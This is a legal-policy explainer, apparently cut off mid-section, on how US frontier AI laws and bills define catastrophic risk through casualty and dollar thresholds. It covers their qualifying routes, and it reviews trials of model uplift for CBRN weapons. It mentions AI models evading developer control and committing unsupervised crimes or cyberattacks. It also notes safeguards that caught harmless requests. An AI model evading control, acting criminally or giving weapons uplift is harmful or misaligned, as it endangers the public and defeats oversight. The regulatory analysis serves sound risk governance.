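# Which kinds of harm count towards the casualty and dollar figures in AI laws

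## What has to be true before a death or a dollar counts?

Since 2024, American legislators have written several laws and bills on the most powerful AI models that define a catastrophe partly by numbers. The usual figure is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Each law or bill also lists routes, the kinds of event or conduct that the harm must come from. For example, an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out a cyberattack with nobody supervising it. Under the laws enacted so far, a disaster that reaches the figure in some other way does not count as a catastrophe.

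The pattern goes back to the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have barred developers from releasing a large AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes it defined. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes his objection that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. This lighter law consists mostly of duties to publish and report, and has been in force since January 2026.

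New York and Illinois followed with their own laws, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Hochul thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaces the 2025 text and copies California's definition almost word for word. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the duties to publish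 a safety framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it passes, it is meant to displace much of what the three states have enacted.

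All three state laws and the federal bill define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words. SB 53 uses the term to set what large developers must report, and does not forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. The law applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If a harm falls outside the definition, a developer can leave it out of all these documents.

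SB 53 has a separate list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, and parts of that list have a much lower threshold. Developers must report loss of control of a frontier model if it injures one person. The FRONTIER Act would attach more legal consequences to the main definition than California did. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

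### SB 53's definition, piece by piece

The definition opens with a "foreseeable and material risk", so nobody has to have died for it to apply. This suits a law about planning documents, because the developer has to ask whether a harm of the right size and kind is a real prospect that a careful company could see coming. It is unclear how unlikely a harm must be before the company may ignore it. California's SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not "foreseeable" or "material".

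The risk must also be that the company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. This covers much more than public release. "Use" includes running a model only for the company's own staff, and "storage" presumably includes keeping a model on a server from which somebody might steal it. Material contribution is a looser link than sole cause, so the harm can count even if a human attacker also helped cause it. But the model has to be a frontier model, so a smaller system that helped to kill a thousand people would pose no catastrophic risk under the statute. The legislators knew about this gap and conceded in their findings that models from smaller companies may become dangerous enough to need another law.

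An event can meet the threshold through either casualties or property damage. The casualty threshold is "more than 50 people", so the smallest number that counts is 51. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries are enough. The property threshold is more than $1 billion in damage or loss, and the property may be intangible. Casualties and property damage can't be combined to meet the threshold, so an event with 50 casualties and exactly $1 billion in damage does not qualify.

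The harm must also arise from "a single incident", so a developer does not add up unconnected injuries over a year. It can be hard to tell where one incident ends and the next begins, especially when software does the same thing in many places at once. If a model acting on its own cheated 2,000 people out of $600,000 each, the loss would be $1.2 billion, but the wording gives no test for whether that is one incident or 2,000.

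That incident has to involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things, and these are the routes:

- giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (a crime-equivalence test);
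- evading the control of its developer or user (control evasion, for short).

Last, the harm must not fall under an exclusion. The statute excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that falls in share value do not count as property damage either.

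Put together, the test looks like this:

> foreseeable and material risk **and** material contribution by a developer's frontier model **and** (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured **or** more than $1 billion in property damage) **and** a single incident **and** (CBRN weapon **or** unsupervised cyberattack or crime **or** control evasion) **and** no exclusion

The conditions in brackets are joined by "and", so a risk must meet all of them to fall under the law. Where a condition contains "or", meeting any one of its options is enough.

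### "And", where some summaries have "or"

Several published accounts of SB 53 wrongly treat the casualty and dollar figure as one of four separate ways a risk can count as catastrophic. Under the law, the harm must meet that figure and also result from a model helping with a CBRN weapon, committing an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or evading control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the figure and these three routes as four bullet points, with an "or" before the last. *SB 53*, a guide from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, does the same.

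The statute gives the figure before the list, then ties the harm to a single incident involving a frontier model "doing any of the following". The list that follows has three items.

Suppose a frontier model gives an engineering firm a wrong load calculation. The firm's engineers check and approve it, and the bridge they build collapses and kills 60 people. Under the four-bullet version, the risk of such a collapse is catastrophic because it meets the first bullet. SB 53 would not classify it that way. The collapse reaches the casualty figure, but the model did not help with a weapon, do anything resembling a crime on its own, or escape anyone's control. The four-bullet version would also wrongly classify as catastrophic a model's help with a nerve agent that could kill at most three people, which SB 53 would exclude because it falls 48 casualties short.

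Wharton also reports that industry representatives complain that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk too broadly. If the bullets were right, that complaint would be very hard to answer, because a model that briefly escaped its developer's control and harmed no one would be in the same legal category as a pandemic.

The staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opens with a synopsis that shortens the definition in a different way. It gives only the figure, as over 50 deaths or a billion dollars' worth of damage, and omits the routes and the seriously injured, although the full definition appears a page or so later. Both the Future of Privacy Forum and Wharton write "50 or more" people, while the statute's threshold is more than 50. That error changes the threshold by one person and matters far less than the misplaced "or".

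SB 53 has no comma between "property" and "arising from a single incident", which leaves some room for argument. Lawyers sometimes read a trailing phrase like that as applying only to the item just before it, here the property damage. On that reading, a billion-dollar loss would count only if it came about by one of the routes the statute lists, while 51 deaths would count whatever their cause. That reading is strained, because two of the listed crimes are murder and assault, and it would be odd to ask whether an AI system had done something equivalent to murder only in order to count the property it destroyed. The legislature's findings also name the dangers it had in mind, "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", and these closely match the listed routes.

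New York and Illinois copied the sentence without adding a comma. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds one after "property", which makes it much clearer that both casualties and dollar damage must come from a single incident and through one of the listed routes. Trahan's office reads the bill this way in its summary, which describes 50 or more casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident in which the model does one of the listed things.

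### Not SB 1047's list with a new number

SB 53's routes are similar to those in the older SB 1047, but its larger dollar figure is not the only difference. The legal blog Inside Global Tech summarised SB 1047's critical harms as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused through CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or unsupervised acts that would be criminal if a human did them. A catch-all clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. Two of the differences between the bills are easy to miss.

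SB 1047 covered cyberattacks only when they hit critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power and water. SB 53 has no such condition, so an attack on a chain of clothing shops could qualify if it caused more than $1 billion in property loss. But SB 53 is narrower in another way, because the model has to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight, whereas SB 1047 also covered models that gave instructions for one.

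The other difference is control evasion, which was not among SB 1047's critical harms. If a model acted on its own in ways a user had not requested, the bill classed this as an "AI safety incident", which developers would have had to report within 72 hours because it raised the risk of a critical harm. If the model had then caused a disaster, the disaster would still have had to fit one of the other routes or the catch-all clause. Under SB 53, control evasion is itself a route, but it must come with a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

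Critics object that these figures are too low to be called "catastrophic", since one airliner crash can kill more than 50 people and one bad storm can destroy more than $1 billion in property. They argue that if ordinary accidents can reach the figures, laws meant for extraordinary dangers will burden AI developers over harms of a size that societies already live with.

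## How did the list of routes change between 2024 and 2026?

The objection to a low figure matters little if few ordinary accidents can reach that figure by a listed route. Legislators have rewritten the list of routes several times since spring 2024 and have also changed the figure.

| Text | Figure | CBRN weapon | Cyberattack | AI's own crimes | Control evasion | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
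| SB 1047, March 2024 | Mass casualties for weapons; at least $500 million in damage for cyberattacks and crimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Mass casualties for every named route; or at least $500 million for cyberattacks and crimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
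| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
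| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 listed its four routes separately. The enacted version and the texts modelled on it combine cyberattacks and the AI's own crimes into one item, so their lists have three items even though the table has four columns.

### Spring 2024: "hazardous capabilities"

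SB 1047 began with a different term. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, the March text dealt with models that had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to bring about one of four things:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage or more;
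- the same amount of damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without one of the large models that the bill covered. If a terrorist could cause the same harm about as easily using library books, the model's capability did not count as hazardous.

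Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out every hazardous capability on this list, with a margin for safety. The assessment had to allow for abilities that would appear only after outside experts had trained the model further. A developer that could rule out every capability was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Otherwise, it had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down.

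The March text had no casualty number. It used the phrase "mass casualties" only for weapons and didn't define it. For cyberattacks and crimes, it had only a dollar figure. Under a literal reading, a cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of patients, but broke little equipment, could have counted only under the fourth item.

The first recorded complaint about the size of the $500 million figure came from a supporter of the bill, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It called the figure "remarkably high" and asked Wiener to drop it for both cyberattacks and crimes. Its practical argument was that the amount of damage is hard to test for. A developer can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a power station's controls, but it's much harder to find out whether the resulting damage would be $400 million or $600 million.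 The institute also wanted property damage to count when someone used a CBRN weapon.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". This is the closest thing in these records to criticism of an open-ended list. But the group was objecting to the bill's duties as a whole, including the duty to anticipate what other people might do with a model, and it did not single out the fourth item.

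### June 2024: the robot with a knife

In its June 2024 analysis, the Assembly's privacy committee explained that the bill had been switching between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", and defined one term by referring to the other. The committee kept "critical harm" and rewrote the bill around the risk that a model would cause or enable such a harm.

The committee also removed the exemption for developers who could rule out hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that nobody can test a model before training it, and the committee agreed that the timing was confusing. The committee also reasoned that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size are risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. From then on, the list described what every covered developer had to prevent.

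The committee also removed the comparison with a world without the model. It gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered this harm, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife, so the harm might not have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without AI. Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had only meant to leave out information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee added an exclusion for publicly accessible information instead. It admitted that this was imperfect, partly because the information online might itself have come from another advanced AI.

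The robot case was part of a broader problem with the old test. The test's comparison with what a person would have managed without the model works well when the model gives advice, but badly when it acts by itself. People commit assault, theft and fraud every day without technical help, so a test of difficulty can completely miss what is new about an AI doing these things, which is that no human has to.

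The committee made some less noticed changes as well:

- Mass casualties became an alternative to the $500 million figure for cyberattacks and crimes, which dealt with the hospital case.
- Damage from several related cyberattacks could be added together.
- The crimes had to be serious or violent felonies.
- "Threats" became "harms" in the fourth item.

It did not adopt the Future of Life Institute's proposal on property damage from weapons. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript.

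LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four more amended versions after that, the last dated 22 August. By then the crime-equivalence test was no longer limited to serious or violent felonies and covered a much wider range of offences. The old comparison had not quite disappeared. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill after the August amendments, predicted that judges would often ask whether a malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. This was now a question about causation, so developers no longer had to answer it before deciding whether a harm was on the list.

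### What the catch-all clause did

The fourth item stayed in the bill through every round of amendments. In the version the legislature passed, it covered other grave harms to public safety and security that were as severe as those already listed. This catch-all left SB 1047's list open-ended, so a harm could count because of its severity, even if it didn't involve a weapon, a cyberattack or anything resembling a crime. A covered model still had to cause or materially enable the harm, and the exclusions still applied.

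Suppose a model helps someone build a radiological bomb that contaminates a port. The clean-up costs $10 billion, but people evacuate in time and hardly anyone is hurt. This attack would not have met the weapons item, which required mass casualties. It would have had a good chance of qualifying under the catch-all clause, since it is hard to argue that contaminating a port is less grave than a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage.

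The bridge that collapses because of a model's wrong load calculation is a harder case. Its 60 deaths may be comparable in severity to "mass casualties", but the bill never put a number on that phrase. Even with legal advice, a developer could not have been sure in advance whether they were.

Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it. A judge who read SB 1047's clause this way might have confined it to deliberate attacks and crime-like conduct, which would have excluded the bridge. But the drafters required comparable severity without mentioning comparable kind, which would have given a judge a decent reason to read the clause more broadly.

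In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person thought a court could easily stretch the words "other grave harms" to fit a scenario the commenters were debating. Another offered to bet that judges would stick to the text. The bill was later vetoed, so no court ever had to interpret the phrase.

The vagueness in SB 1047 would have mattered a good deal, because a company unsure what counted as a critical harm would have been unsure whether it could lawfully release its product. A vague item would matter much less in a disclosure law like SB 53. Yet of Wiener's two bills, SB 1047 had the open list and SB 53 has the closed one, the reverse of what one might have expected.

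### SB 53 starts with a closed list

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of academics and policy experts. In its June 2025 report, the group advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. In its July 2025 analysis, the Assembly privacy committee used that advice to explain SB 53's new list.

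The text of 8 July defined catastrophic risk by a threshold, then harm to more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and a "dangerous capability". A separate definition listed four such capabilities: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, cyberattacks, serious crimes with limited human involvement, and evading control. The list did not include a general category for anything else of similar gravity.

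According to the committee, each of the four routes would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. A search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model could guide them through making a new one. The figure was high so that the law would capture "only the most dire situations". The committee was relying on both the list of routes and the figure to keep the law narrow. A defender of the figure would make the same argument against the charge that it is too low.

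The same committee had removed this comparison from SB 1047 a year earlier. In 2024 developers would have had to apply it to each harm, but in 2025 the committee used it only to justify the choice of routes. It suits weapons and cyberattacks but is weak for theft or assault, which have never needed an expert. For those, the committee relied on the fact that frontier models can operate with little or no human prompting. That is a better argument, and the same fact explains why the stabbing robot had been a problem for the old test.

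In July, two months before the final text, the committee cut the figure from 100 people to the present 50. It explained its other amendments at some length, including new audits, a revenue threshold and faster incident reports, but gave no reason for halving the number of casualties. The change appears only in the marked-up bill, which the committee introduced with a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". Moving from 100 to 50 isn't a clean-up. Critics who think the figure is too low therefore have no official reasoning to respond to.

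The same mark-up replaced "serious or violent felony" with a short list of named crimes, also without explanation.

### September 2025: the capabilities lose their separate role

Under the committee's July amendments, some duties would have depended on the list of dangerous capabilities but not on the casualty figure. Developers would have had to publish the thresholds they used to recognise each dangerous capability and tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one. For instance, if tests showed that a model had crossed its developer's threshold for evading control, the developer would have had to report it even if nobody could foresee 51 casualties.

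The amendments of 5 September folded the capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and removed the duty to report a newly reached capability. Developers now have to describe how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so a capability counts only if it comes with a foreseeable risk of harm above the casualty or dollar figure. In its September 2025 analysis, the committee listed this merger among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it did not say which opponents had asked for it.

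The September text is also narrower in other ways. In July the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the September text keeps only "single incident". The model that cheats 2,000 people is a doubtful case under the enacted law, but it would clearly have met the July wording, since its frauds together are a scheme or a course of conduct. The drafters also tightened the routes themselves, for example by requiring that a cyberattack happen without meaningful human oversight.

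### Nobody explained why the catch-all clause was missing

The July text of SB 53 did not contain a catch-all clause, so no committee had to remove one. That may be why the record contains so little about its absence. The privacy committee discussed the bill in July and September, and both times it described SB 1047 at length and called SB 53 narrower, but it did not mention that SB 1047's list was open and SB 53's was closed.

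The people who wrote to the committee in September did not address the point either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which opposed the bill unless amended, complained about its revenue threshold, its treatment of companies that modify other firms' models, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and fines. They did not ask for a shorter list of routes or welcome the decision to close it. Anthropic, which supported the bill, described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", without mentioning routes. Newsom had not criticized the catch-all clause in his veto message either.

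Wiener most likely dropped the open-ended clause because he needed a bill that the governor would sign, and the clause was easy to leave out. The working group's advice also pointed towards a closed list, because it is difficult to show that a harm goes beyond the dangers of older technology if nobody has said what the harm is. This explanation is an inference, as neither Wiener nor the committee gave it as a reason.

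Closing the list also excluded less than it may seem, because SB 53 expanded the named routes at the same time. It applies both the casualty figure and the dollar figure to every route, so the contaminated port now counts without a catch-all clause. It also added control evasion as a route. Closing the list did remove cover for disasters that the drafters did not list, such as the bridge.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

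New York's legislature had already passed a shorter list in the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act set the threshold at 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion, and included only two routes: CBRN weapons, and conduct by an AI without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. It had no catch-all clause. A cyberattack could count if the model carried it out alone and the attack was a qualifying crime, but the definition didn't cover a model that helped human hackers. It also didn't cover a model that evaded control, unless the model then did something criminal or somebody used it for a CBRN weapon. California's privacy committee said in July 2025 that the two states' bills "similarly define the types of risks", although California's bill had four routes and New York's had two.

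The amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 adopted California's text, which widened the definition in some respects and narrowed it in another. The minimum number of casualties fell from 100 to 51, and control evasion became a route. But the 2025 act had covered a broad class of crimes, as SB 1047 did, while California's text names only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

Illinois's SB 315 adopted the same figure and routes in July 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress that month, uses them too. The closed list would matter most in the federal bill, because the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend or restrict a model depends on the definition. That power would not apply if a model were about to cause a kind of disaster not on the list, however many people were in danger.

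## When does help with a weapon of mass destruction count?

Most of the conduct listed in SB 53 counts only if the AI model acts without supervision or escapes someone's control. Help with a CBRN weapon can count even if the model only answers questions in an ordinary chat window while a person gathers materials, makes the weapon and releases it.

Legislators have worded this route in three ways:

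- SB 1047 covered the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties".
- SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of one.
- The FRONTIER Act would cover "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing one, and it adds cyber weapons to the list.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) described the harm but set no standard for the help a model gave. The model had to cause or "materially enable" the attack, so even a crude hint could have counted if it supplied the one thing an attacker lacked. The bill also put no number on "mass casualties", a term emergency planners often use for any event that overwhelms local hospitals, which a dozen victims might do in a small town.

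SB 53 has a casualty number, so its drafters could leave out "mass casualties" and instead specify that the help must be "expert-level". The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, doesn't define that phrase. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's wording on help with weapons and also leave the phrase undefined. The earlier 2025 version of New York's act covered CBRN weapons without requiring expert-level assistance. A law firm's comparison of the two versions, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lists this requirement among the revisions.

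The word "release" fits a gas or a germ better than a nuclear bomb, but a court would presumably read it to include detonating one. Help with building the bomb counts as creation anyway.

### What "expert-level" could mean

The phrase could describe the quality of the advice, so that help counts if it is as good as an experienced chemist or virologist would give, whoever receives it. Or it could describe the effect on the user, so that help counts if it lets a novice do work that normally takes an expert. Flawless answers that a beginner can't put into practice would count only under the first reading. A model that gives only textbook explanations could still meet the second if it corrects enough of a beginner's mistakes for the beginner to succeed.

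The phrase "expert-level" describes the assistance, which suggests that the test is the quality of the help rather than what anyone achieves with it. The bill's history supports the second reading, because in 2025 the Assembly privacy committee worried that frontier models could guide people through work that used to require expert knowledge.

"Expert-level" could describe the quality of the help or what the help enables novices to do. The choice matters less when the user is a novice, because the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of 51 casualties, and excellent advice that nobody can use doesn't create that risk. It matters more when the user already has training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted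 scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Professional-quality help to a scientist is clearly expert-level if the phrase refers to quality, but it falls outside this part of the definition if the phrase refers only to what novices can do. Excluding it would be strange, since a trained scientist is more likely than a novice to succeed in making a weapon.

### "Not publicly available"

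The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has no expertise requirement. It instead compares the model's help with what the public can already get.

In one case, a new model coaches a user through making a chemical weapon as ably as a professional chemist could, but a free model that anyone can download already coaches just as well. In the other case, an attacker already has the weapon, and a model with access to a company's private files tells the attacker when the guards leave a side door unwatched. Providing that information takes no expertise, but the information isn't public.

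| Case | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Expert coaching that a free model also gives | Counts | Probably does not count |
| A simple but unpublished fact about the guards | Probably does not count | Counts |

SB 53's separate exclusion for public information would not help the developer in the coaching case, because it doesn't treat information as public if people can get it only from another AI model of this kind. The FRONTIER Act contains the same exclusion, and a lawyer could argue that "publicly available" should carry the same limit. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so the point is open. The drafters must have meant available from a source other than the model itself, since a very literal reading could cover help from any model on general sale, which would defeat the phrase's purpose.

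### Developers set their own thresholds

SB 53 leaves it to large developers to set the capability thresholds in their own frameworks, so for now these companies largely decide what "expert-level" means in practice.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model met CB-1 but not CB-2. That judgement suggests the model can give "expert-level" help if the term means enabling people with modest training, but not if it means replacing a top specialist.

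A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. SB 53 allows such revisions, but a large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

### Trials with and without a model

Researchers call the improvement that a model brings "uplift". They usually measure it by setting two groups the same task, giving one group a model and the other only the internet, and comparing the results.

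Early trials found little evidence that AI models help with biological weapons. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. It also cites an exercise by the research institute RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. The models in those tests are now about three years old.

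Results from newer trials differ depending on whether people work at a computer or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could.

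The largest public laboratory trial did not show a clear benefit from using models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without models for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). People with models did get further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so there may have been no benefit.

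One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that nobody can learn from text. The small pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) started from the same concern, that being able to describe a dangerous agent falls far short of being able to make one. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from Hong's trial and found that bad advice was also to blame. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at the computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 began their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the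 hands-on work could have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. Even so, a new trial might not find large uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, on SecureBio's blog, that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection.

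Most of this research has been about biology, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked people with little or no training in the relevant science to write attack plans. Some had a model from the start, some had only ordinary internet search, and some wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

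This trial comes closest to testing both meanings of "expert-level", the quality of the help and its effect. Gupta and colleagues defined expert-level instruction as matching that of a teacher who has a relevant doctorate and is used to explaining technical subjects to non-experts. They separately measured whether people made materially better plans with the model than with public tools. Some model-assisted plans had instructions rated equivalent to an expert's, but the team confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. Some help could therefore count as "expert-level" under SB 53 if the phrase refers to quality, but not if it refers to effect.

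The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial, which is much smaller. The developer gave 20 novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus from a past pandemic. Ten used the developer's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and the developer concluded that neither model offers novices material help.

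The trial's design does not support so strong a conclusion. The trial had no group without a model, and groups of ten can easily miss a rare success. If a model enabled one novice in ten, a group of ten would contain no successes about 35% of the time. One Beam user and two Kimi users did score above zero. The report treats a high scorer as an outlier, which is reasonable if the question is about the average user, but an attack needs only one competent person. The comparison with an existing model fits the FRONTIER Act's test fairly well, because it shows whether Beam adds anything to what people can already get. It fits SB 53 less well, because under that law help can be expert-level even if an older model gives it too.

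### Safeguards on the 2026 models

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When the company launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent questions on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

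Safeguards of this kind don't always work. In Zhang's trial, where participants used earlier models, almost 90% reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

A model that refuses to answer gives no assistance, so a working safeguard lowers the risk. But a developer can't rule out weapons assistance just because the public version of its model refuses. SB 53 has developers describe how they assess a model's capabilities separately from how they mitigate the danger. The definition also covers storage, so developers have to consider that someone could steal a copy of the model and run it without the company's filters.

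### From better plans to 51 casualties

Even a flawless trial would leave most of the legal question unanswered. Whether a model creates a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties depends on how many people will try to use it for an attack, how likely they are to succeed with its help, and how many people a successful attack would hurt. Trials of novices provide evidence about the chance of success, but they usually report only how much a model changes it. If a novice's chance of making a weapon is 1 in 10,000, a 1.4-fold improvement raises it to 1.4 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 10, the same improvement raises it to 1.4 in 10, so the danger is a thousand times greater even though the trial result is the same.

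Gupta and colleagues come closest to addressing the casualty figure. Their scenarios all involved at least 100 casualties, and experts estimated how likely each plan was to achieve its scenario's goal. These estimates are still opinions about written plans that nobody carried out. The organisers also chose the weapon and the target in advance, so they assumed the scale of the attack rather than estimating it.

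These measurements can show that the route to a weapon is open, but deciding whether it could lead to 51 casualties takes a judgement about the weapon. For a contagious disease the judgement is easy, because an outbreak that spreads at all could pass 50 victims, and it would hardly matter if the threshold were 100 or 500. The threshold matters more for chemical attacks, many of which would hurt fewer people than that. Radiological weapons may be more likely to reach the $1 billion figure, since contamination can be extremely expensive even when few people are hurt. Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons, but their experts scored the likelihood of mass casualties and not the cost of cleaning up.

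## When does a cyberattack count?

Under SB 53's cyberattack provision, an attack counts only if the model carries it out itself with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Helping a human hacker through a billion-dollar attack therefore doesn't count under that provision, although the law does count a model's help with a nerve agent even if a person is in charge the whole time.

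The texts word the route differently:

- SB 1047, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" attacks on critical infrastructure.
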